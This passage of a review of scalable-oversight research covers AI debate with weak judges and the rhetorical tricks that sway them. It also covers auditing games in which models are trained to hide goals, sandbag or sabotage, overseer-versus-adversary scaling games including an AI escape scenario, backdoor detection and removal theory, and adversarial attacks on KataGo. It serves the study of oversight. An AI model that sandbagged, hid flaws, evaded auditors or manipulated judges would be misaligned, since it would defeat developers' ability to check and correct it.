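The results up to 2024 were mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two AI models that could read a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who could not read the story chose between them. Debate helped judges choose the correct answer, and human judges did better than AI judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including some in which the judge had all the information the debaters had. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate was not significantly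 better in those tasks than asking the judge the question directly.

The difference suggests that part of the early benefit came from debaters quoting the story, which gave the judge evidence the judge could not otherwise get. When the judge can already see everything, debaters can help only by improving the judge's reasoning, which is the kind of help a supervisor of more capable AI systems would usually need.

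### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied judges who could see everything. A model solved a problem and argued for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. For comparison, the solver defended its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

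They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognises right and wrong solutions. A judge that approves everything scores poorly, as it would under the Matthews correlation coefficient.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from adding the critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 65% | 14.0 |
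| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 59% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 52% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | 15.7 |

The critic made a real difference in three pairings, though the gain in the first row was only 7.3 points with simpler instructions. The differences of 1.4 and −0.2 points are small enough to be chance. The judges' ability to solve the problems does not explain the pattern, since the two that solved the fewest gained as much as any.

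Elasky and colleagues found that in the three successful pairings, the critic assessed solutions better than the judge, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often once it had a critique to read. The judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's checking were both missing in the same two pairings, these five pairings can't show whether one matters more than the other.

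When the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions that it rejected stayed about the same. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution rewards a mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

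The judges' accuracy depended heavily on whether the critic was right. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a follow-up post by the same team, reports the judges' recall, which is roughly the share of solutions they labelled correctly. In the first pairing, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop probably reflects harder problems, since those are the ones a critic gets wrong. The critic and judge also came from the same family of models and may have shared blind spots.

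The experiment shows that a weaker judge can make use of a better-informed critic. Because these critics were free to agree with the solver and nobody had trained them to win, it provides less evidence about a contest in which one side has to defend a falsehood.

### People who start with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, did assign one debater a falsehood. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten technologies unfamiliar to most people, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. The 507 participants, across five versions of the experiment, each chose a statement before and after the argument. About half began with a mistaken belief about the technology in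 general, for example that nobody had built a working supersonic aircraft.

In the basic version, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In another version, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, true or false, while the participant asked questions. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19 and climate change, also found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one adviser.

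The contrast is weaker than these figures suggest. Guessing between two statements should give about 50% accuracy, and the debate group started well below that, so some of its rise may be a return to normal. The final accuracies differ by about nine points. The published percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and with groups that size, a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. A third group, whose members read a debate before discussing it with one another, provides better support. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% before the discussion began, but this rise is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

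People who were more confident were right more often. Among those who judged alone or before a discussion, 61.3% were right after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could therefore keep only the confident verdicts, but would have to discard the rest.

The same debates affected AI judges differently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models changed by about three points or less. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, which may be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, a drop almost certainly too large to be chance. Even at 78.95%, Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the human participants.

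Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it gives a judge information it lacks. The AI judges' training data probably included many of the facts, so they had less to learn. This would fit the 2024 results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a judge with nothing to learn should be as accurate as before, and Gemma lost a third of its accuracy. Another possibility is that a judge much weaker than the debaters can't follow their arguments well enough to reject the false one.

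The team also instructed AI judges to hold the mistaken beliefs, to make them more like the human judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself fairly often after a debate, and its overall accuracy rose from 50.25% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 held the false belief slightly more strongly. The team had told these judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough, so the results may partly measure which instruction each model prioritized.

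### Rhetoric that helps whoever uses it

Those debaters argued plainly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. Their debates concern four detective stories with known solutions. One AI debater accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect, and neither may invent facts. The team then rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways:

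- at greater length, with more supporting detail than the argument needs
- in technical or legal-sounding language
- with a logical fallacy, such as misrepresenting the other side's case
- by repeatedly returning to the facts that the side had presented first, so that the judge would see everything else in their light

Each of 369 people judged one debate and was offered a small bonus for naming the culprit. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Long-windedness had the largest estimated effect (11.1 points) and fallacies the smallest (7.1), but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one technique. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from about 51% without the rewriting to 52% with it, because the team had rewritten the true side as often as the false side.

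When the first speaker used a rhetorical trick, 66.9% of people sided with the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used one. The average effect of 8.6 points is half that difference. But when neither speaker used a trick, 70.8% sided with the first speaker. Taken at face value, rhetoric helped the second speaker a great deal and the first speaker not at all. Only 72 people judged the debates without tricks, so this may be chance, but the idea that rhetoric helps both sides equally comes partly from the statistical model.

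Two features of the design probably make rhetoric look stronger than it would be in a real debate. The team kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the rebuttals answered the original argument instead of the rewritten one. A live opponent could have pointed out the fallacy or the padding, which is what the second debater is there to do. However, the design may also understate the effect of rhetoric, because the debaters had not been trained to find the tricks that work best.

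Pointing out a trick might help, but the evidence is indirect. About 30% of the people who saw a rewritten debate could say afterwards which side had used a trick. They sided with that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at naming the culprit. Unlike the participants in Carro and colleagues' study, the most confident people here were right less than half the time.

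The truth may have had some advantage in the plain debates even though accuracy was only 51%, because the questions were unusually misleading. The false suspect in each story was the innocent character whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. In these debates, people were right 75% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second, the opposite of the advantage in Kovařík and Carey's model. But the order was fixed for each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may simply have been easier. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% in one story to 29% in another.

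### What rhetoric does to an advantage

Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used rhetoric, but a simple calculation shows what to expect. Suppose that judges decide a quarter of debates on rhetoric and the rest on the evidence, and that the truthful side wins 70% of those decided on the evidence. If both sides are equally good at rhetoric, each wins half of the debates decided on it. The truthful side then wins 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 50%, or 65%, of all debates. If judges decide half of all debates on rhetoric, the figure is 60%. When both sides are equally good at rhetoric, it therefore reduces the truthful side's advantage but can't reverse it.

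If instead only the dishonest side uses rhetoric, and it wins every debate that rhetoric decides, the truthful side wins 52.5% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second. One-sided rhetoric can easily reverse a small advantage. People in Carro and colleagues' basic debates ended up 7.6 points above guessing. A shift of 8.6 points towards the false side would more than cancel that advantage, if the effect carried over from detective stories to technology.

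Some tricks are easier for a dishonest debater to use. An honest debater can write at length or use technical words without saying anything untrue, but can't misrepresent the opponent's case. However, AI debate rewards winning, so a model that defends the right answer may learn to use fallacies too. That would keep the debaters evenly matched but make the verdicts a less reliable guide to the truth.

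### Juries instead of single judges

If a single judge is easy to sway, a developer could use several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews the mathematics, which began with the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each judge is right 40% of the time, larger juries do worse. A majority of three is then right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%.

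The second case matters for safety because a dishonest debater will look for questions that most judges get wrong. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for research because of this concern. Carro and colleagues describe the paper as arguing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries could reduce the risk if their members are diverse enough not to share the same biases.

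Carro and colleagues tested parts of this proposal. When they combined people's verdicts into group votes, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident people's votes counted for more, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Most of the rise came from the debate rather than the voting, since 61.3% of the people in the same pool were right individually. For comparison, three independent judges who are each right 61.3% of the time would reach 66.7% by majority vote. Letting people discuss the question made no difference.

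Discussion among identical AI judges sometimes did harm, and a mistaken majority was harder to shift than a correct one. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the correct answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with a mistaken answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Requiring agreement made matters worse, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% in panels where most judges had started with the right belief.

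The pattern reversed when the panels mixed different models and gave them different personal backgrounds. In mixed panels of seven, lone or outnumbered judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This supports the case for diversity, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the different models from that of the different backgrounds. The team tested voting only in panels of identical AI judges, where going from three judges to seven brought no reliable gain. They did not test voting in mixed AI panels, which is what the theory recommends.

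Different AI models may still be too alike to serve as independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine leading models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together they gave about as much information as two independent judges, because they made the same mistakes. If the errors of every pair of judges have the same correlation r, then n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For nine judges to be equivalent to two, r must be about 0.44, and with that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/r, or about 2.3. Similarly, in *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

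Juries can at least limit the damage if a debater learns to fool one member. *RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted judge can distort a jury's average score without limit, while a more robust way of averaging can tolerate corruption of up to half the jury. That works only if the same argument doesn't fool the other judges too. People may not be independent enough either, since Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors.

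Another approach is to design debate rules that allow for a fallible judge. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, though nobody knows which ones, and looks for a protocol that still works. Whether this assumption helps depends on who chooses the questions. A judge who errs on 1% of typical questions may err on most of those that a skilled liar steers the debate towards. In Carro and colleagues' study, the researchers chose the statements that debaters defended, so the measured gains apply to ordinary falsehoods and not to the ones that judges find hardest to reject.

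## Red teams that hide a flaw in a model and blue teams that look for it

Before releasing an AI model, developers often run an alignment audit, a search for harmful tendencies such as deceiving users or sabotaging the company's work. Unlike an honest debater, who has an opponent's claims to attack, an auditor may not know whether anything is wrong with the model. If the auditors find nothing, either the model is sound or they missed something.

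Auditing games help show which is more likely. A red team trains a flaw into a model, and a blue team that doesn't know what the flaw is looks for it. The organisers know the flaw, so they can count how often the blue team finds it. The red team is the degrader and the blue team is the builder, which has to show that the model behaves well in every kind of situation before clearing it.

### Games with human auditors

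Anthropic proposed this test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The red team gave a model a goal related to reward hacking and trained it to keep the goal secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the goal.

Four teams and one model are too few to establish a success rate, and the same people can't repeat the exercise because they now know the flaw. Anthropic's July 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that auditors differ in skill and that recruiting enough experts for reliable statistics is nearly impossible.

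A later game went much worse for the blue team. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. Their red team supplied five models, two of which were sandbagging, and the rules let it make the three harmless ones look suspicious. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each of the two sandbagging models was sandbagging, and at most 50% confident that any of the harmless ones was.

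In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three harmless models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. It then caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still misjudged three of the five.

The result shows that 240 hours of expert work didn't produce reliable verdicts. It doesn't show that the blue team was worse than guessing, because tossing a coin for each model would give two or fewer correct answers half the time. The false accusations matter as much as the missed sandbagger. Each harmless oddity took time to investigate, as do the true but distracting facts in Kovařík and Carey's model of debate.

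Concealment seems to make a flaw much harder to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and two harmless ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models, and a researcher had two hours to review the results. The researcher judged all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was trying to sabotage the company.

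The AI auditor working alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had difficulty recognising which of its many findings mattered. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The harmless models also misbehaved more than the models Anthropic releases, so the saboteurs stood out less. All three would have been obvious from their scores if compared with a released model.

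The two games differed in their models, flaws and rules, so the difference between two hours and 240 doesn't measure how much concealment hinders the blue team. Taylor and colleagues also point out that their red team trained the sandbagging in directly. A malicious developer might do the same, but flaws that arise by accident could be easier to detect.

### Larger tests with AI auditors

Unlike people, AI auditors can restart the same game from scratch as often as the organisers want. Anthropic built one that could chat with a model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. It succeeded in 13% of its attempts at the hidden-goal game, and in 42% when the company ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings.

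If the attempts had been independent, four would have had a 43% chance of at least one success. The copies therefore probably made some of the same mistakes, or correct findings got lost among wrong ones. Individual auditors tended to fixate on their early hypotheses. The auditor might also succeed less often in a new game, because the company had used this one to develop it.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it will rarely admit to. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model, makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any guess is right. Each figure below averages 16 attempts per model.

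| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes many varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI that gets the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Summaries of conversations from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

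Each behaviour appears in four models that differ only in how the team trained them. The training method affected the auditor's success as much as the tools did. Averaged across the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time against the training method that was easiest to audit and 22.2% against the hardest. Against the hardest, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. A red team that chooses the right training method can therefore cancel most of the benefit the blue team gets from better tools.

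Some tools did harm by misleading the auditor. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor spent its time on those. The auditor also failed to use some useful tools. In two thirds of the attempts where it could have the model continue a piece of text, it never did.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easier than thinking of the right one. In one case, the auditor read summaries that plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but mistook this for flattery. In an audit, unlike in the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, nobody names a flaw for the auditor to check.

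The benchmark makes the auditor's task easier in one respect, because every model has a flaw and wrong guesses carry no penalty. It does not measure the false alarms that defeated the blue team in the sandbagging game. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a flaw trained into a model separately may leave clearer traces than one that develops during ordinary training. On the other hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a stronger auditor might use the same tools better.

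Newer methods have brought modest progress on the benchmark as a whole. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small addition to a model that trains it to report behaviours it has learned. With this addition, the auditor succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method tested in the paper. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool, so the improvement may be only one percentage point.

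*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a better method of steering models towards honesty reached about 83% to 91%. The method was tested only on the two groups that are easier to audit, where the best of the original tools had already reached 82.6% and 86.6%.

Auditors can also test how quickly a model learns the behaviour they suspect. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small fraction of its adjustable parameters change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere needs little change to show it everywhere, while a model without it has to learn it from scratch. If too many parameters can change, both models learn the behaviour and the test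 can't tell them apart.

The first test of the limited training used five pairs of small models, in which one model of each pair had a hidden behaviour. The training could distinguish the two models in a pair, while ten ordinary ways of drawing out the behaviour could not. Limited training also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. An earlier, large search had found that the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. After training with 5% of the parameters, the model did this 64% as strongly as after training with all of them. For two behaviours the search had not found, lashing out in anger and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero.

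With this method, the auditor has to guess the behaviour but not the situation that triggers it. That could save a lot of work, because a list of worrying behaviours is much shorter than a list of everything someone might say to a model. Kane and colleagues also used it to distinguish seven AuditBench models from an unaltered one, but they had chosen models whose behaviour was relatively clear. They have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

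### Which side gains more from ability

A success rate in one game doesn't show whether the blue team will keep up as AI models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having many models play both sides of four games. In each game, an overseer tries to stop or expose an adversary.

Each model gets two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as adversary, because it may be better at one role than the other. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the adversary's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). That chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, about 24% when the overseer is rated 200 points lower, and about 9% when it is rated 400 points lower.

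Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. They expected performance in a game to stay flat until a model is able enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. The slope of the rising part is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general ability.

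Suppose the overseer's slope is 1, the adversary's is 0.5, and the two start with equal ratings in the game. If both models gain 400 points of general ability, the overseer gains 400 points in the game and the adversary gains 200. The overseer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 76%. If the slopes were reversed, that chance would fall to 24%.

The most worrying pattern would be a game in which the adversary has the steeper slope. Only one of the four games showed it:

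| Game | Overseer's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Overseer's success against an adversary 400 points more able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As five villagers, identify the secret killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault planted in a computer program | Adversary | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer | Overseer | 9.4% |

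The 51.7% figure for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. The figures for the other games look much worse, but an overseer playing at random almost never wins those games.

Debaters' ratings hardly changed with general ability, as Engels and colleagues expected, because the two debaters argue against each other. Judges' ratings rose on three of the four sets of questions and stayed mostly flat on the fourth. This suggests that a better judge can help, as in some of the experiments with weaker judges, but it does not suggest that truth has an advantage.

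In Backdoor Code, the adversary's success rises more steeply with capability than the overseer's because more capable models are better at programming, not at concealment. An adversary lost if the overseer found its planted fault, but also if the fault didn't work or the altered program failed the original tests. More capable models won more often because they avoided the last two failures more often. Once the fault worked, they were no better at getting it past the overseer.

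Overseers had the steeper slope in Wargames but still won less than a tenth of the time at the 400-point gap. The slope measures only how the contest changes as models improve, so the side with the steeper slope can still start at a disadvantage. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend games that favour the overseer at the start and in which general ability helps the overseer more than its opponent.

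The percentages in the table already reflect the best number of steps for bridging the gap through nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The overseer has to win at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally able. Against an adversary 400 points more able, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. If the gap is split into two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, all three succeed 56% of the time. Extra steps help only when the rules favour the overseer. Without that advantage, a single step would succeed 9% of the time, and two steps would both succeed only 6% of the time.

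The paper lists several reasons for caution. The games are simplified, and the adversaries were following instructions to misbehave rather than acting on goals they had acquired in training. In Wargames, the adversary only describes an escape, and a third model decides whether it worked. The planted faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people. The estimates for nested oversight assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested and that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next.

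The ratings also measure each side's ability rather than its effort. An asymmetry in effort would appear if one side could win more often by using more time or computation, but these games did not vary those amounts.

### When a planted flaw can be detected

Mathematicians have studied a narrower version of the problem, in which the flaw is a backdoor. A backdoor makes a model misbehave on certain inputs, called triggers, and behave normally on almost all others. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim and two colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor that no practical inspection of the model can detect.

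*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the defender an easier task. The defender sees one input at a time and decides whether it is a trigger, rather than deciding whether the model has a backdoor. Developers could use such a defence to monitor a model while it is working.

In their game, the attacker first chooses a model from a known family and a source of inputs. One input is then picked at random as the trigger. The attacker must change the model's answer to the trigger while changing its answers to no more than a small share, ε, of all inputs. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary random input or the altered model with its trigger, and must say which it received.

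The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker chose it, either of the two models could equally well be the original.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, defence is reliable when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the family's VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family's models are, is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no answers.

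The defender learns a replacement for the suspect model from that model's own answers. It takes a random sample of inputs, records the suspect model's answers, and uses them to predict the answer to the input in question. It repeats this with many samples and takes the majority prediction. If the suspect model gives a different answer, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. A sample of about 200,000 answers has at most a 20% chance of including a changed one, so most samples are clean. Each sample is also large enough for the prediction to be wrong on no more than 0.5% of ordinary inputs. With enough samples, the proof limits the defender's overall chance of error to about 1.5%. If the backdoor changed one answer in a thousand, samples would have to shrink to about 200 answers to stay clean,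 which is too few to learn from.

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game because it leaves the defender more clean answers. This reverses the usual advantage of hiding a flaw where nobody looks. However, large neural networks have very high VC dimensions, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

The method can also take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for families of models that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. But they prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for programs in general, because the attacker can scramble the program so that the defender learns nothing useful from its workings. Obfuscated arguments limit debate's guarantee in the same way.

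**Defence can take much less computation than learning when the model's structure is visible.** A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf, which gives the answer. A change that affects very few inputs has to depend on many questions, so it sits at the end of a long path. A leaf 20 questions deep receives about one random input in a million, so a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most about one random input in a thousand that deep. The defender can flag any input that travels unusually far, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

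Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it recognises training and to stop cooperating when it doesn't. They say the comparison between the two is flawed because the situations in which such a system would misbehave depend on how it was built and trained, not on chance. A replacement learned from the system's answers might also acquire the same problem, since learning caused it in the original.

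They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a model reaches an answer, as in the decision tree. Developers would also have an advantage over the defender in the game, because they can inspect the whole training process.

### Removing a flaw without finding it

A defender may not need to find the flaw to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

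The simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers on a clock face with n positions. It answers a random 15% of questions wrongly, and nobody knows which ones. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. With 100 positions and u = 57, 20 + 30 becomes 77 + 73, which gives 150, or 50 on the clock.

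All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), which is worse than running the program once. But if the user repeats the process 101 times with a new u each time, the majority answer is right about 99% of the time. This works even if the program always gets 20 + 30 wrong when given that sum directly.

The errors in this example are random, but an attacker's would not be, so Goldwasser and colleagues developed more careful methods for AI models. Suppose a tax authority buys a model that estimates how much tax a person owes, and the seller has secretly made it give low estimates for favoured clients. If the true amount is close to a linear function of the information in the tax return, the authority can estimate a client's tax without running the model on that client's data. It can choose two other points on a straight line through the client's data, run the model on those, and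 extend the line to get the client's figure.

The method chooses the two points so that each, on its own, looks like a random input. If an attacker has corrupted only a small share of inputs, both points will therefore usually be uncorrupted. The authority repeats the process with other pairs and takes the median, so that a few bad answers have little effect on the result.

This method avoids the asymmetry because the defender's effort depends on how common the wrong answers are, not on how well the attacker has hidden them. The defender needs only most of the model's answers to be good, and can check that by testing a modest random sample instead of searching every place where a flaw might be. To defeat the method, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of the answers, which the same test would reveal. Chen and colleagues' random checks of a robust argument work for a similar reason.

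The defence can also need fewer correct examples than training a new linear model, which requires more of them as the number of inputs, n, grows. The basic method needs no new examples, and the number of queries it makes to the suspect model doesn't depend on n. But extending a line magnifies errors. With 100 inputs, the suspect model's ordinary answers have to be accurate to within a twentieth of a cent for the method to get within $1 of the right amount. A second method reduces this magnification if the noise in the true data is not malicious.

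Goldwasser and colleagues measure success differently from Christiano and colleagues. They promise an answer that is accurate on average, though not necessarily right for every person, and practically the same whether or not the seller planted a backdoor. In exchange, they let the attacker choose the input to target, which Christiano and colleagues choose at random.

The method's main restriction is that the true answers must follow a known simple pattern, such as a function close to linear or to a low-degree polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every possible pattern. Nobody knows such a pattern for most of what people ask language models. The method also assumes that the flaw is rare, so it would not remove a slight bias that affects every answer.

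Taylor and colleagues found something similar in practice. Their blue team couldn't reliably identify the sandbagging models, but training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored the full performance of every one of them. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This made the training a poor way to detect sandbagging, but it didn't matter when the aim was to remove it. They recommend that developers use such training before they rely on a test of dangerous abilities.

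The correct answer had to come from the same kind of test the models were sandbagging on, and training on other tasks did not work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models trained to underperform may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals. Both ways of removing sandbagging depend on something the red team doesn't control, either a known pattern in the true answers or a correct example of the task. Developers may have neither when they ask a model to do research whose results nobody can check.

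## Go programs beaten by much weaker opponents

Developers who can't find a system's flaws might hope to remove them by training it against strong opponents. The board game Go is a favourable test of this approach because the best Go programs play far better than people, they learn by playing against themselves, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

### Why self-play should leave nothing to exploit

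When a program trains by playing against a copy of itself, the copy can exploit the program's weaknesses, which should teach the program to fix them. Mathematicians have proved that some idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium.

Two copies of a Go program that take turns playing black each win half of their games on average. If their shared strategy is an equilibrium, no opponent can win more than half of its games against it, because otherwise one copy would gain by switching to that opponent's strategy. A program's exploitability is how far the best possible opponent's win rate against it exceeds 50%. A program that loses 97% of its games to some opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points.

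Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so real training can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Self-play can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who learns to beat the latest strategy may become vulnerable to an older one. Some theorists expected such cycles to become rare among very strong Go players.

### The attack on KataGo

In Go, players capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. It also searches possible continuations before it moves.

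Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

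The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The adversary took 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo did not search. The researchers then gave KataGo a simple rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack against the repaired program. The new adversary was trained with 14% as much computation as KataGo and won 97% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour.

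This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects its mistake only one move before the capture.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed three games to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, in what seem to have been ordinary games, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong news report.

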